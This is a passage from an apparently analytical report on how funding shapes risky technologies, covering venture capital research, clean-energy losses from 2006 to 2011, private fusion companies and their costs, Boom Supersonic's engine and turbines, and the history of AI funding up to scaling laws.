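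The results look more like a move towards riskier bets in busy periods than a drop in investors' standards, because lower standards should also have made the successes smaller. But the money may not have caused the move, since risky new technologies might themselves attract money. To separate the two explanations, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised one to two years earlier. Pension funds and endowments tend to treat buyout and venture funds as one category, so when buyout funds raise a lot, venture funds do too, for reasons that have little to do with new technology. The shift towards riskier start-ups was even stronger when the researchers used only the part of the increase in venture funding that buyout fund-raising predicted. The method assumes that buyout fund-raising does not predict how risky inventions will be two years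 later, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

Inexperienced investors had more failures in busy periods without bigger successes to make up for them. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only experienced firms made money from the riskier investments, but they lacked the data to calculate returns.

Plentiful money also makes it safer to start something that will need more money later. In a separate theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call the danger that later funding will be scarce "financing risk", and propose that extremely novel technologies may need a hot market to get through their early years. In the earlier example, the $4 million test gains the investor $2 million on average if the second round is certain to be funded. If there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will have the money for that round, the average gain falls to zero. Publicly funded projects can face the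 same danger. DOE put Livermore's mirror machine into storage as soon as it was complete.

### Cheaper tests and cloud computing

Until 2006 an internet start-up had to buy enough servers for the customers it hoped to attract. That year Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in small amounts, so a start-up could begin with very little and add more if customers came. Ewens and colleagues used this change to study how the cost of a first test affects what investors fund. Their sample was 8,961 companies that first raised money between 2002 and 2010. They compared companies in industries that could use rented computing, such as software and online retail, with companies in industries that could not, such as drugs, semiconductors and energy.

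First rounds in the industries that benefited shrank by 15% to 27% relative to those in other industries. The number of companies getting a first round each year rose from about 375 to over 700 in the industries that benefited, and from about 350 to 450 in the others. In the industries that benefited, investors backed younger and less experienced founders, took fewer board seats and abandoned more companies after one round. The companies that did raise a second round had gained 15% to 20% more in value than comparable companies in other industries.

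The staged example predicts this. When the first test costs $2 million instead of $4 million, a company with a one-in-ten chance of passing becomes worth backing, and its value rises tenfold if it passes, compared with fivefold for a company with a one-in-five chance. Ewens and colleagues concluded that the iPhone, open-source software and the financial crisis could not explain the change. Three years after the first round, surviving companies had raised as much in total as similar ones in other industries, so the cloud made it cheaper to find out whether a business would work, but no cheaper to run a large one.

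Investors did not cut the number of first investments they made in the other industries, but those industries' share fell because the same partners could now learn much more quickly and cheaply whether a software company would succeed.

### Clean energy, 2006 to 2011

Some policymakers hoped venture capital could produce an energy transition that paid for itself, according to *Venture Capital and clean technology* (2018). From 2006 to 2011, venture firms put more than $25 billion into clean energy and lost over half of it. Gaddy and colleagues calculated what the early investors got back.

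| What the company did | Returned per dollar invested |
|---|---|
| Energy software, including smart devices | $3.50 |
| Financed and installed proven technology | $0.25 |
| Other services, such as recycling and consulting | $0.20 |
| Developed new materials, chemicals or processes | $0.17 |
| Combined existing hardware in new ways | $0.05 |

Nanosolar, Solyndra and Miasole made solar panels from a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium, which promised to be lighter than silicon and cheap to process. The companies could prove the disputed cost claim only by building factories, while silicon manufacturers were expanding with methods they already knew. Solyndra went bankrupt despite about $500 million in federal loan guarantees.

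Some of the losses were bad luck, as the financial crisis made credit scarce, natural gas got cheaper, and Chinese factories produced a glut of solar panels. Energy software made money in the same years, though largely thanks to Nest, a thermostat maker that Google bought for $3.2 billion. Clean-energy companies from 2010 gained 45% a year with Nest included, but lost 23% a year if Nest is counted as an ordinary software company.

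Gaddy and colleagues had to estimate some figures, so they assumed that early investors owned 12% of each company and counted a company as worthless if it had raised no money for three years. Their data stopped at the end of 2014, so a design that took longer to work would still count as a failure. That is a fair way to judge a ten-year fund's investment but a less fair way to judge the technology.

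They gave four reasons why new energy science was a poor fit for venture funds. Development took longer than three to five years, and companies often had to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while still working on the technology. The products competed on price with cheap silicon, oil or gas, and the big energy firms rarely bought start-ups. Investors therefore spent about ten times as much as they would have on a comparable software company before they learned whether the idea had a chance of succeeding.

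Drug development is also slow and expensive, but about 6% of medical start-ups found a buyer on good terms, compared with fewer than 4% in clean energy. The gap is small, but a few sales can decide a fund's result. Large drug companies will buy a start-up whose drug has passed an important stage of regulatory testing, years before the drug goes on sale. A clinical trial works much like a decisive test, because the buyer, seller and regulator know beforehand what will count as success. Makers of new solar materials had no equivalent trial, so they had to prove themselves by selling panels.

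### Which disputed designs suit a venture fund

Venture capital suits a disputed design if investors can find out whether the doubters are right with a few million dollars and a year or two, and if somebody will then buy the company. Time matters because an investor who wants 25% a year values $100 million in four years at about $41 million today, but $100 million in ten years at only $11 million. A design that takes ten years to prove therefore needs almost four times the payoff of one that takes four.

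In a 2020 review, the economists Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda worried that only a narrow range of technologies fits what venture investors need. They found that the 50 largest firms, about 5% of those that raised funds from 2014 to 2018, raised half of all the money. A small group of partners therefore decides which risky technologies get funded, although the range widens a little when one partner can approve an investment alone.

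Other funders can make a slow, expensive design suitable for venture capital. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, uses the term "tough tech" for ventures that build on new science and have no clear market yet. WIPO (2020) says governments can help by paying for early experiments, which reduces the technical risk, and by buying the product, which reduces the market risk. If a government paid $21 million of the cost of the $25 million test in the earlier example, a fund would have to put up only $4 million and would need a 13% chance of success instead of 83%.

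## Private money in fusion and supersonic flight, 2010 to 2026

Private investors have put more than $14 billion into fusion, most of it since 2021, although it looks like a poor match for venture capital. A single experiment can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the first sales are years away, and no established company is waiting to buy a start-up that passes an early test. A smaller group of investors has funded the development of a new supersonic airliner, a goal Congress gave up in 1971.

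### Old designs with new owners

Companies are now developing three designs that American laboratories had dropped or run out of money for: the stellarator, the magnetic mirror and the compact plasma ring of the LSX experiment. Helion and TAE Technologies use plasma rings like the one in LSX, in which currents inside the plasma supply much of the field that holds it. Realta Fusion is working on mirrors. Proxima Fusion, in Munich, is designing a stellarator based on research at the German institute that built a very large one.

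Some early backers, including the technology billionaires Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman, could also wait longer for returns than a ten-year fund allows. Gates's Breakthrough Energy Ventures set up its first fund to last twenty years.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of MIT in 2018, has the most money of any private fusion company. It is using the tokamak, the design governments favour most, but at a much smaller size. Its magnets are made from a newer superconductor that works in stronger fields. The plasma pressure a tokamak can hold rises roughly with the square of the field, and at a given temperature the fusion power per cubic metre rises with the square of the pressure. Doubling the field therefore lets the same volume produce about sixteen times as much power.

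In September 2021 CFS and MIT ran a large test magnet at 20 tesla, about 400,000 times the strength of the Earth's field, and CFS raised $1.8 billion within three months. The test removed one doubt about the magnets, but the plasma still has to be tested in SPARC, a tokamak that CFS is assembling in Massachusetts. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* gives SPARC's predicted output as 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power, more than ten times the heating power. Marlin (2026), in *‘It’ll take more’: CFS nets another $1B to chase nuclear fusion dream*, a repost of a Canary Media article, puts SPARC at about 80% complete in July 2026, with net energy due by 2027.

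SPARC could be a decisive test of the physics, because supporters and sceptics both judge plasmas by the ratio of fusion power to heating power. The record for a tokamak is about two-thirds, which the Joint European Torus (JET) in Britain reached in 1997. But that ratio leaves out the electricity the whole machine uses. In a 2023 experiment that set a record for total fusion energy, JET drew about 500 megawatts of electricity, while its fusion power could have generated only about 7 megawatts. John Holdren, a physicist and former science adviser to President Barack Obama, makes this comparison in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024).

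CFS plans to follow SPARC with ARC, a 400-megawatt power station in Virginia, in the early 2030s. Bloomberg's *Gates-Backed Firm Says Its Fusion Tech Validated to Make Power* (2026) reports the company's claim that five peer-reviewed papers validate the plant's physics. Those papers are calculations about an unbuilt machine, so SPARC's results will be much better evidence.

### What the other companies have to prove

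Helion fires two rings of plasma at each other from opposite ends of a tube and squeezes the merged ring with magnets. As fusion heats the plasma, the plasma pushes back against the magnetic field and drives a current in the coils, so the machine needs no steam turbine. The same process should recover most of the energy used in each pulse.

Suppose a pulse takes 100 units of energy and fusion adds 20. If the coils recover 95% of the total, Helion gets back 114 units and has 14 to sell. If they recover 80%, it gets back 96 and loses energy on every pulse. It breaks even at about 83%. Helion also wants to burn deuterium with helium-3, which releases more of its energy in a form the coils can recover than deuterium with tritium does, but needs a much hotter plasma.

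The table covers Helion and five other companies. The dates are the companies' own targets.

| Company | Design | Money raised | Target | Still to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | Compact tokamak with strong magnets | $4 billion | Net energy by 2027, power station in the early 2030s | More fusion power than heating, then long running |
| Helion | Colliding plasma rings, squeezed in pulses | About $1.5 billion | Electricity for Microsoft by 2028 | That the coils recover enough energy |
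| TAE | Plasma ring sustained by particle beams | About $1.3 billion before its listing | Power station in the early 2030s | That it can burn hydrogen and boron, which need over a billion degrees |
| Pacific Fusion | Electrical pulse that crushes a fuel capsule | $900 million promised in 2024 | More energy out than the machine stores, by about 2030 | Rapid firing and cheap capsules |
| Proxima Fusion | Stellarator | $518 million in the year to July 2026 | Power station in the 2030s | That it can build twisted magnets precisely and cheaply |
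| General Fusion | Plasma crushed by a collapsing metal wall | Over $300 million before its listing | Power station in the mid-2030s | A plasma about ten times hotter |

General Fusion announced in October 2026 that it had heated plasma past 1,000 electronvolts, or about 12 million degrees, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). The Soviet T-3 tokamak reached that temperature in the 1960s, though by a different method.

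Like companies that use lasers, Pacific Fusion has the problem that each shot destroys a fuel pellet. Holdren puts the cost of pellets at Livermore's National Ignition Facility, the most successful laser experiment, at around $10,000 each. If one pellet yielded 5 megajoules of electricity, a power station would use 720 pellets per MWh, which would cost $7.2 million. At five cents each, the 720 pellets would cost $36.

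### Half the money went to four companies

The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, surveyed 56 companies for its 2026 report. They had raised $4.48 billion in the year to July and $14.24 billion in total, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). The year's total was 69 percent higher than the previous year's, according to Marshall's *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (2026).

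CFS raised $863 million of the $4.48 billion, Proxima $518 million, Helion $465 million and Inertia Enterprises, a laser company, $450 million. Those four took 51% of the year's money. The other 52 companies averaged about $42 million each, enough for only a small experiment.

Two weeks after the survey, CFS announced another $1 billion, the largest round in fusion since its own in 2021. By its own count, the company then had about 30% of all the capital the industry had ever raised. Adding the new round to the survey's total puts its share at about 26%, and the combined share of CFS and Helion at about 36%. Private funding is still less concentrated than the American government's spending in 1995, when tokamaks received nearly nine-tenths of the magnetic fusion budget. Only 48% of the companies in the survey work on any kind of magnetic confinement, though this figure doesn't account for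 how much money each has raised.

*Fusion Power's Newest Problem Is People Secretly Making Nukes* (Phelan, 2026) links to a report that Helion's June funding round valued the company at $15.5 billion. At that price, $465 million buys 3% of the company, so a few optimists may have set the value of the rest, as Miller's argument predicts. The buyers may also have seen test results that outsiders had not.

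TAE and General Fusion have become the first fusion companies to list on Nasdaq. A listing lets early investors sell before anyone has built a power station, which removes one obstacle to venture funding. It also lets doubters sell the shares short, if they can borrow enough of them.

### What fusion electricity might cost

Bob Mumgaard, who runs CFS, argues that fusion must deliver power at around $50 per MWh to spread widely, according to *Fusion Energy*, a Power Magazine commentary by an executive at a company that supplies the industry. His figure is a target. Helion has in the past projected about $10 per MWh.

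Published estimates are much higher. Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Too cheap to meter?*, collected cost figures from 56 studies and ran 10,000 simulations for each kind of plant, drawing the construction cost at random from the published range. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) cites the industry and investor reports in the table. *Nuclear fusion for AI* (2026) examines fusion as a power source for data centres.

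| Source | First plants, per MWh | Later plants, per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Mumgaard's target | | $50 |
| Industry and investor reports | $150 to $200 | $60 to $100 |
| Böhnlein and colleagues, magnetic designs | $207 | $115 for the tenth |
| *Nuclear fusion for AI*, magnetic designs | | $140 |

The Berlin team's figures are in 2018 dollars, so $207 is about $270 at 2026 prices. Even the independent estimates may be too low, because most of the studies behind them come from reactor designers.

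These numbers differ because they rest on different assumptions. The Berlin model assumes the first magnetic plants will run 75% of the time. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to produce substantial power within ten years, but perhaps only in bursts of up to 20 seconds, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). If a plant ran 40% of the time, its power would cost about $380 per MWh instead of $207.

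The model also assumes that investors accept a 7% return. With a 12% return, which is still low for an unproven technology, and otherwise the same inputs, the first plant's power would cost about $345. The team found that financing rates of 3% to 5% would cut costs by 19% to 38%.

The Berlin estimates leave out waste, decommissioning and the replacement of worn parts. Critics think replacement could be the largest problem. Fast neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion weaken steel and make it radioactive, so crews may have to rebuild the inside of the reactor often, by remote control, while the plant earns nothing.

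The widest disagreement is over how fast costs will fall. The Berlin inputs imply a drop of nearly 20% each time the number of plants doubles. Tang, Noll and colleagues, in *Nuclear energy*, concluded that magnetic and laser fusion were unlikely to become competitive because their costs would fall slowly. Sabine, in *Costly Fusion, Measuring Breakthroughs, Sunlight on Demand, and UAPs*, gives that paper's range as 2% to 8% per doubling, compared with the 8% to 20% that forecasters usually assume. The number of plants needed, starting from $207 and assuming the whole cost falls at the same rate, is as follows.

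| Fall in cost per doubling | Plants needed to reach $100 | Plants needed to reach $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | About 80 |
| 8% | About 420 | About 130,000 |
| 2% | Never, in practice | Never, in practice |

Plants of 1,000 megawatts each, if 130,000 were built, would produce many times the electricity the world uses. So Mumgaard's target requires either costs that fall quickly as plants are built or a first plant far cheaper than the published estimates. CFS is in effect counting on a cheaper first plant, since a smaller machine needs less material.

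Tang and colleagues allow for designs that differ from today's leading ones, which might include small pulsed machines like Helion's. Early plants could also sell power where electricity is expensive. The *Retrospective of the ARPA-E BETHE-GAMOW-Era Fusion Programs and Project Cohorts* (2025), a review of research funded by DOE's agency for high-risk energy projects, recommends starting in such markets and adding heat storage so that plants can sell when prices are high.

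Owners of AI data centres may be the customers most willing to pay extra. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Helion, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) says Google and the oil company Eni will take more than half of ARC's output. Like the airlines' options on Concorde, these agreements carry little risk for the buyers, who pay only for delivered power. Google and Eni have also invested in CFS, which is a stronger sign of confidence.

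Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s, but expects commercial reactors only around mid-century. Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. He also worries that the rush to commercialise could lock in "technological dead ends" and waste venture capital. He admits he has not followed fusion closely since 2017, so he may give too little weight to the new magnets.

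### Paying only for results

The US government now supports some of these companies without choosing a winner. Under DOE's Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program, which began in 2022, a company proposes a series of targets and agrees with DOE on a payment for each. The company does the work with its own money, outside experts check the result, and DOE pays only if the company met the target. NASA had used similar contracts to help private companies develop cargo spacecraft.

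In 2023 DOE selected eight fusion companies and committed $46 million for the first 18 months. Two were working on tokamaks, two on stellarators, two on lasers, one on a mirror and one on a pinch. Because private investors were paying for the hardware, DOE could support most of the designs it had once stopped funding, at about an eighth of the cost of Livermore's unused mirror machine.

The sum is about 1% of what the industry raised in the year to July 2026, so the outside review probably matters more to the companies than the cash. Commonwealth Fusion Systems cited DOE's approval of its milestones in August 2026 as a sign that its power station design was mature.

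Milestone payments also stop by default when a company misses a target, whereas the AEC would have had to decide to close Model C. But companies propose their own targets, and a company with a weak design has a reason to choose vague ones, as in Gans's model. DOE's experts therefore have to reject vague targets as well as check results.

Private investors can use the same method. Pacific Fusion's backers agreed to release their $900 million in steps as the company met its targets.

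### An airliner without an engine

Boom Supersonic is trying to avoid Concorde's costs by flying slightly slower. InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026) compares Concorde with Boom's planned airliner, Overture. Concorde's engines had afterburners, which spray extra fuel into the exhaust for more thrust and are very noisy. Overture would cruise at Mach 1.7 without them and carry 60 to 80 passengers, compared with about 100 on Concorde. At that speed, air brought to a stop against the aircraft would reach about 70 °C, compared with about 120 °C at Mach 2, so Boom can use lighter materials than aluminium. Boom promises fares similar to today's business class.

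Boom's design needs an engine that does not exist. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and General Electric, Safran and Pratt & Whitney declined to take part, according to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026). One likely reason is that the market is small. Boom's 130 aircraft on order would need 520 engines plus spares, while a successful engine for ordinary airliners sells in the thousands. Boom decided to develop its own engine, Symphony.

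In January 2025 Boom's small demonstrator, XB-1, flew faster than sound. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) describes it as the first independently developed jet to do so. The flights also showed that an aircraft can fly slightly faster than sound without its boom reaching the ground, because sound travels faster in the warmer air lower down, which bends the shock wave upwards. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to lift the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land.

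XB-1 used old military engines and carried no passengers, so its flights tested the aerodynamics but not engine cost, fuel or maintenance.

### Gas turbines for data centres

In December 2025 Boom Supersonic announced that it would also sell a power generator based on its engine technology. A jet engine has a core, in which a compressor squeezes air, a combustor burns fuel in the compressed air and a turbine drives the compressor. In an aircraft the core also turns a fan to push it forward, but on the ground the core can turn a generator instead. A core built for the hot air of supersonic flight should also cope well with hot weather, and Boom says its 42-megawatt turbine, Superpower, keeps its full output up to 110 °F (43 °C).

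Boom's turbines came at a good time. AI companies want power faster than utilities can supply it, and GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold all it can build through 2028. Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, ordered 29 of Boom's turbines. *Company Building World's Fastest Airliner to Use Same Supersonic Tech* reports that Boom has a backlog of more than $1.25 billion and a new $300 million funding round. If Crusoe's order makes up the whole backlog, each turbine sells for about $43 million.

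Boom fired a prototype engine core on 21 November 2026, running its compressor, combustor and turbine together for the first time, as Ryan (2026) reports in *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*. The core started on the second attempt and ran briefly. Blake Scholl, Boom's founder, said the team had put the odds of a start below 50%. Boom plans to test a complete engine in mid-2027 and to begin delivering turbines at about the same time, which leaves little room to fix whatever the test reveals, the same problem that the pioneer plants in the RAND study ran into.

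United Airlines has agreed to buy 15 of Boom Supersonic's Overtures if they meet its requirements, with an option on 35 more. Boom had aimed to certify the airliner and carry its first passengers in 2029, but Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, said in October 2026, "It's not going to happen in '29," according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). Boom's order book has not grown since June 2024, when the company finished its airliner factory and gave the same figure of 130, including pre-orders.

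Boom says the turbines will pay for the aircraft, and the plan is reasonable. The turbine and the aircraft engine share more than 75% of their parts, so turbine customers will pay for much of the core's development. Thousands of hours of running on the ground will also expose the core's faults before it carries passengers. Without data centres to buy the turbines, Boom might not have found the money to build a core.

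The turbine profits may be too small to pay for Overture, though. Boom has estimated that the airliner would cost $6 billion to $8 billion to develop. Its turbine factory is meant to produce 2,000 megawatts a year, or about 48 turbines, worth about $2 billion at $43 million each. If Boom made a 15% profit on those sales and spent all of it on Overture, covering the development cost would take 20 to 27 years, or 10 to 13 years at a 30% profit. Boom would have to borrow or raise more money, and investors might reasonably ask why it should go into an airliner instead of a second turbine factory.

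The turbines also need the same engineers as Overture, and turbine customers have delivery dates. Whirlwind's engineers scrapped their flight trainer's cockpit once they saw other uses for the computer, and Boom could likewise drop Overture. By late 2026 the turbine business was paying for the part of the engine that both products need. Overture's fan, airframe and certification still depended on money that Boom had yet to raise or earn.

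## How capital gathered behind one approach to AI, 1969 to 2024

By 2024 nearly all private money in artificial intelligence (AI) backed neural networks, an approach that most funders had dropped around 1970. Spending has been far larger since 2025.

### Rules against networks

AI began with two rival approaches. In symbolic AI, programmers write down facts and rules, and the computer reasons by applying them. A neural network learns from examples instead of following written rules. It consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights, and it adjusts the weights when it gives a wrong answer.

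The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for AI's first meeting, a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Warren Weaver, who had earlier doubted Whirlwind, was one of the foundation officials who were sceptical at first.

The US military soon became the main funder and supported both architectures. The Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons, the most important early neural networks, while the Air Force and the Navy supported Marvin Minsky's early work at MIT, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Funding shifted toward symbolic AI after 1962, when the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), opened a computing office that put most of its AI money into MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, where that approach dominated.

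In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could not do. For example, if each unit sees only a limited part of a picture, such a network cannot tell whether a figure is in one piece. Many researchers and funders took the book as a verdict on all neural networks. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, points out that the proofs did not cover networks with several layers, about which Minsky and Papert offered only a pessimistic guess. Rosenblatt's side had less money and less access to computers, and could not change people's minds.

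Olazaran starts from a theory in which technical merit cannot explain who wins a scientific dispute, so the thesis was bound to find social causes. Funders also had a sound reason for doubt, since no method of training networks with several layers was widely known in 1969. But they used the proofs in *Perceptrons* to settle a broader question than the proofs addressed.

### Governments lose patience

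Symbolic AI then had trouble of its own. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for work on fluid flow, for an independent opinion on AI. His report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), explains that the Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and gives a lay person's view of the field after two months of reading and discussion. Lighthill was especially critical of robotics, and British AI research slowed sharply. *What is science for?*, a historical article, reports that the Council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so his report may partly have reflected what the Council already thought.

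Lighthill's criticisms also reached Washington, where the Defense Department set up its own panel and DARPA moved money from robotics to projects with a clear military use. Congress had pushed in that direction since 1969, when the Mansfield Amendment limited the department to research of direct military value.

DARPA's funding of speech recognition shows why it mattered to agree a test in advance. From 1971 the agency spent $3 million a year for five years on rival systems meant to understand 1,000 spoken words. HARPY, a system from Carnegie, may have met the goals, but nobody had settled the details of the test beforehand. Some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency cancelled the planned second phase. When DARPA returned to speech in 1984, it agreed the tests with researchers first and ran them every year. The most successful methods were statistical ones from outside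 mainstream AI, which the National Research Council took as a reason to support competing approaches. The council also reported a criticism that the yearly tests may have narrowed the range of methods people tried.

Government money for symbolic AI returned in the 1980s. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, spent more than 50 billion yen over about ten years on computers designed for logical reasoning. Partly in response, DARPA announced a ten-year, $1 billion Strategic Computing Program in 1983. Total federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Companies sold expert systems, which contained a specialist's rules, and expensive computers designed to run LISP, the main language of symbolic AI. But the rules went out of date easily, cheaper workstations destroyed the market for LISP machines, and contractors missed their milestones.

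Interest in neural networks revived in the late 1980s, when researchers popularised backpropagation, which can train networks with several layers by working backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. But training was slow, and interest faded again in the 1990s. Bell Laboratories supported Yann LeCun's work on reading handwritten cheques. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began funding a small group, led by Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, that included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The group received a few hundred thousand dollars a year, less than 1% of what DARPA had spent on AI in 1988.

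### Chips made for video games

Most of the mathematics behind modern neural networks was decades old by then. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, blames unsuitable hardware for much of the delay. To calculate one layer, a computer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, separately for every unit. These sums do not depend on one another, so thousands can run at once. Ordinary processors work through complicated instructions mostly one after another, while graphics chips, developed for video games and films, do the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at the same time.

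In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker's term "hardware lottery" describes cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s but had too few customers to pay for improved versions. A new generation of chips typically costs $30 million to $80 million to develop. Sales to video gamers had covered that cost for graphics chips, so neural-network researchers got suitable hardware without persuading anyone to fund its development.

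Hooker's argument is hard to test, as she admits, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. The 1980s are evidence against its strongest form, since symbolic AI stalled even though LISP machines and the Fifth Generation computers were designed for it.

Hardware matters more once an architecture is ahead. Chip makers now design for neural networks, but Hooker notes that capsule networks, an unusual kind, run reasonably well on ordinary processors and very slowly on specialised chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, the network design behind most language models, and suggests that text diffusion could suffer for lack of suitable hardware. This is a form of lock-in, although nobody knows whether either alternative would have been better.

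### The 2012 image contest

ImageNet was a yearly contest in image recognition. Each team trained its program on the same 1.2 million labelled photographs, then ran it on photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret. For each photograph, the program could guess five of 1,000 categories, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which used image features designed by hand, had an error rate of 26.2%, about the same as the previous year's winner.

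The 2012 ImageNet contest came close to a decisive test for image recognition, because supporters and opponents of neural networks had entered under the same rules. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) note in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a graduate student trained AlexNet, the winning entry, on a desktop machine with two graphics chips for only a few thousand dollars. Within months, Google paid $44 million for the new company founded by AlexNet's three creators. By 2015 nearly every leading entry in the contest was a neural network.

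### Scaling laws

AlexNet won over many doubters about neural networks, but funders could not use it to estimate how much better a larger network would be. Researchers found a way to estimate this for language models. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token. The loss can never reach zero because text is not completely predictable.

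Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers of different sizes at OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco. They found that the loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law:

loss = (*K* ÷ compute)^0.05

Compute is the amount of calculation used in training. The team measured it in petaflop-days, and *K* was about 310 million. One petaflop-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion calculations a second. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%.

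| Compute (petaflop-days) | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 1.78 | 17% |
| 30,000 | 1.59 | 20% |

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used about 3,600 petaflop-days of compute. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, so returns diminish steeply. But the scaling law is a straight line on a chart whose axes both rise in multiples of ten, so researchers can fit the line to small, cheap models and extend it to large ones. Kaplan and colleagues expected the law to break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop-days, though that figure could be off by a factor of ten either way.

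The law assumes that the developer splits its compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, a developer would give the model about 5.5 times as many parameters (mostly weights) and train it on 1.8 times as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at Google's DeepMind laboratory. They trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

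loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that even an ideal model would have. The other two terms are the penalties for too small a model and too little text, and *A*, *B*, α and β come from the fit. Compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so for a fixed amount of compute, reducing one penalty increases the other. The best split raises *N* and *D* about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

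The earlier team went wrong partly because it trained every model on the same schedule and treated results from partway through training as if they came from shorter runs. A model stopped early does worse than one whose schedule was planned to end at that point. Most of the team's models were also much smaller than those in the later study.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Gopher, DeepMind's own model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on a broad test of academic knowledge, against 60.0% for Gopher, and cost less to run because it was smaller.

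The result has held up better than the very narrow margins of error on some of its estimates, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company with many users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, so that each answer costs less.

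### A forecast that small runs could check

Scaling laws let developers use small training runs to predict the results of much larger ones, which fusion and supersonic flight projects had mostly been unable to do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the final loss of its largest model from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run started, without using that run's results, and it was very accurate. If the main run cost $100 million, a run with a ten-thousandth of the compute would cost about $10,000.

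Fusion physicists had also fitted lines, which related how long a tokamak holds its heat to its size, current and magnetic field. But they could only check the next point on a line by building the next machine. The RAND team had warned that small plants were a poor guide to full-size ones, and Boeing learned how heavy its swing wing was only after it had won the contract. An AI developer, by contrast, could run a series of cheap tests and stop before the expensive one if the results departed from the line.

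The forecast still had weaknesses as a guide for investors. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that there is no settled explanation of why the loss follows a power law, so investors have no theory for predicting where the trend will end. The 2020 advice was also mistaken, and developers trained large models on too little data as a result. GPT-3, Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia were each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, but Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed at least twelve times as many. A fairly cheap set of experiments corrected the error within two years, much faster than funders discovered the problems with Model C or the swing wing.

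OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, compute and training data, citing competition and safety, so outside investors too had to take the company's word for much of its evidence.

### From a lower loss to a profit

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would mean better results on useful tasks. It usually did on average, but results on individual tasks did not always improve smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, point out that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. An investor who had seen only the smaller models would have had little reason to expect that jump.

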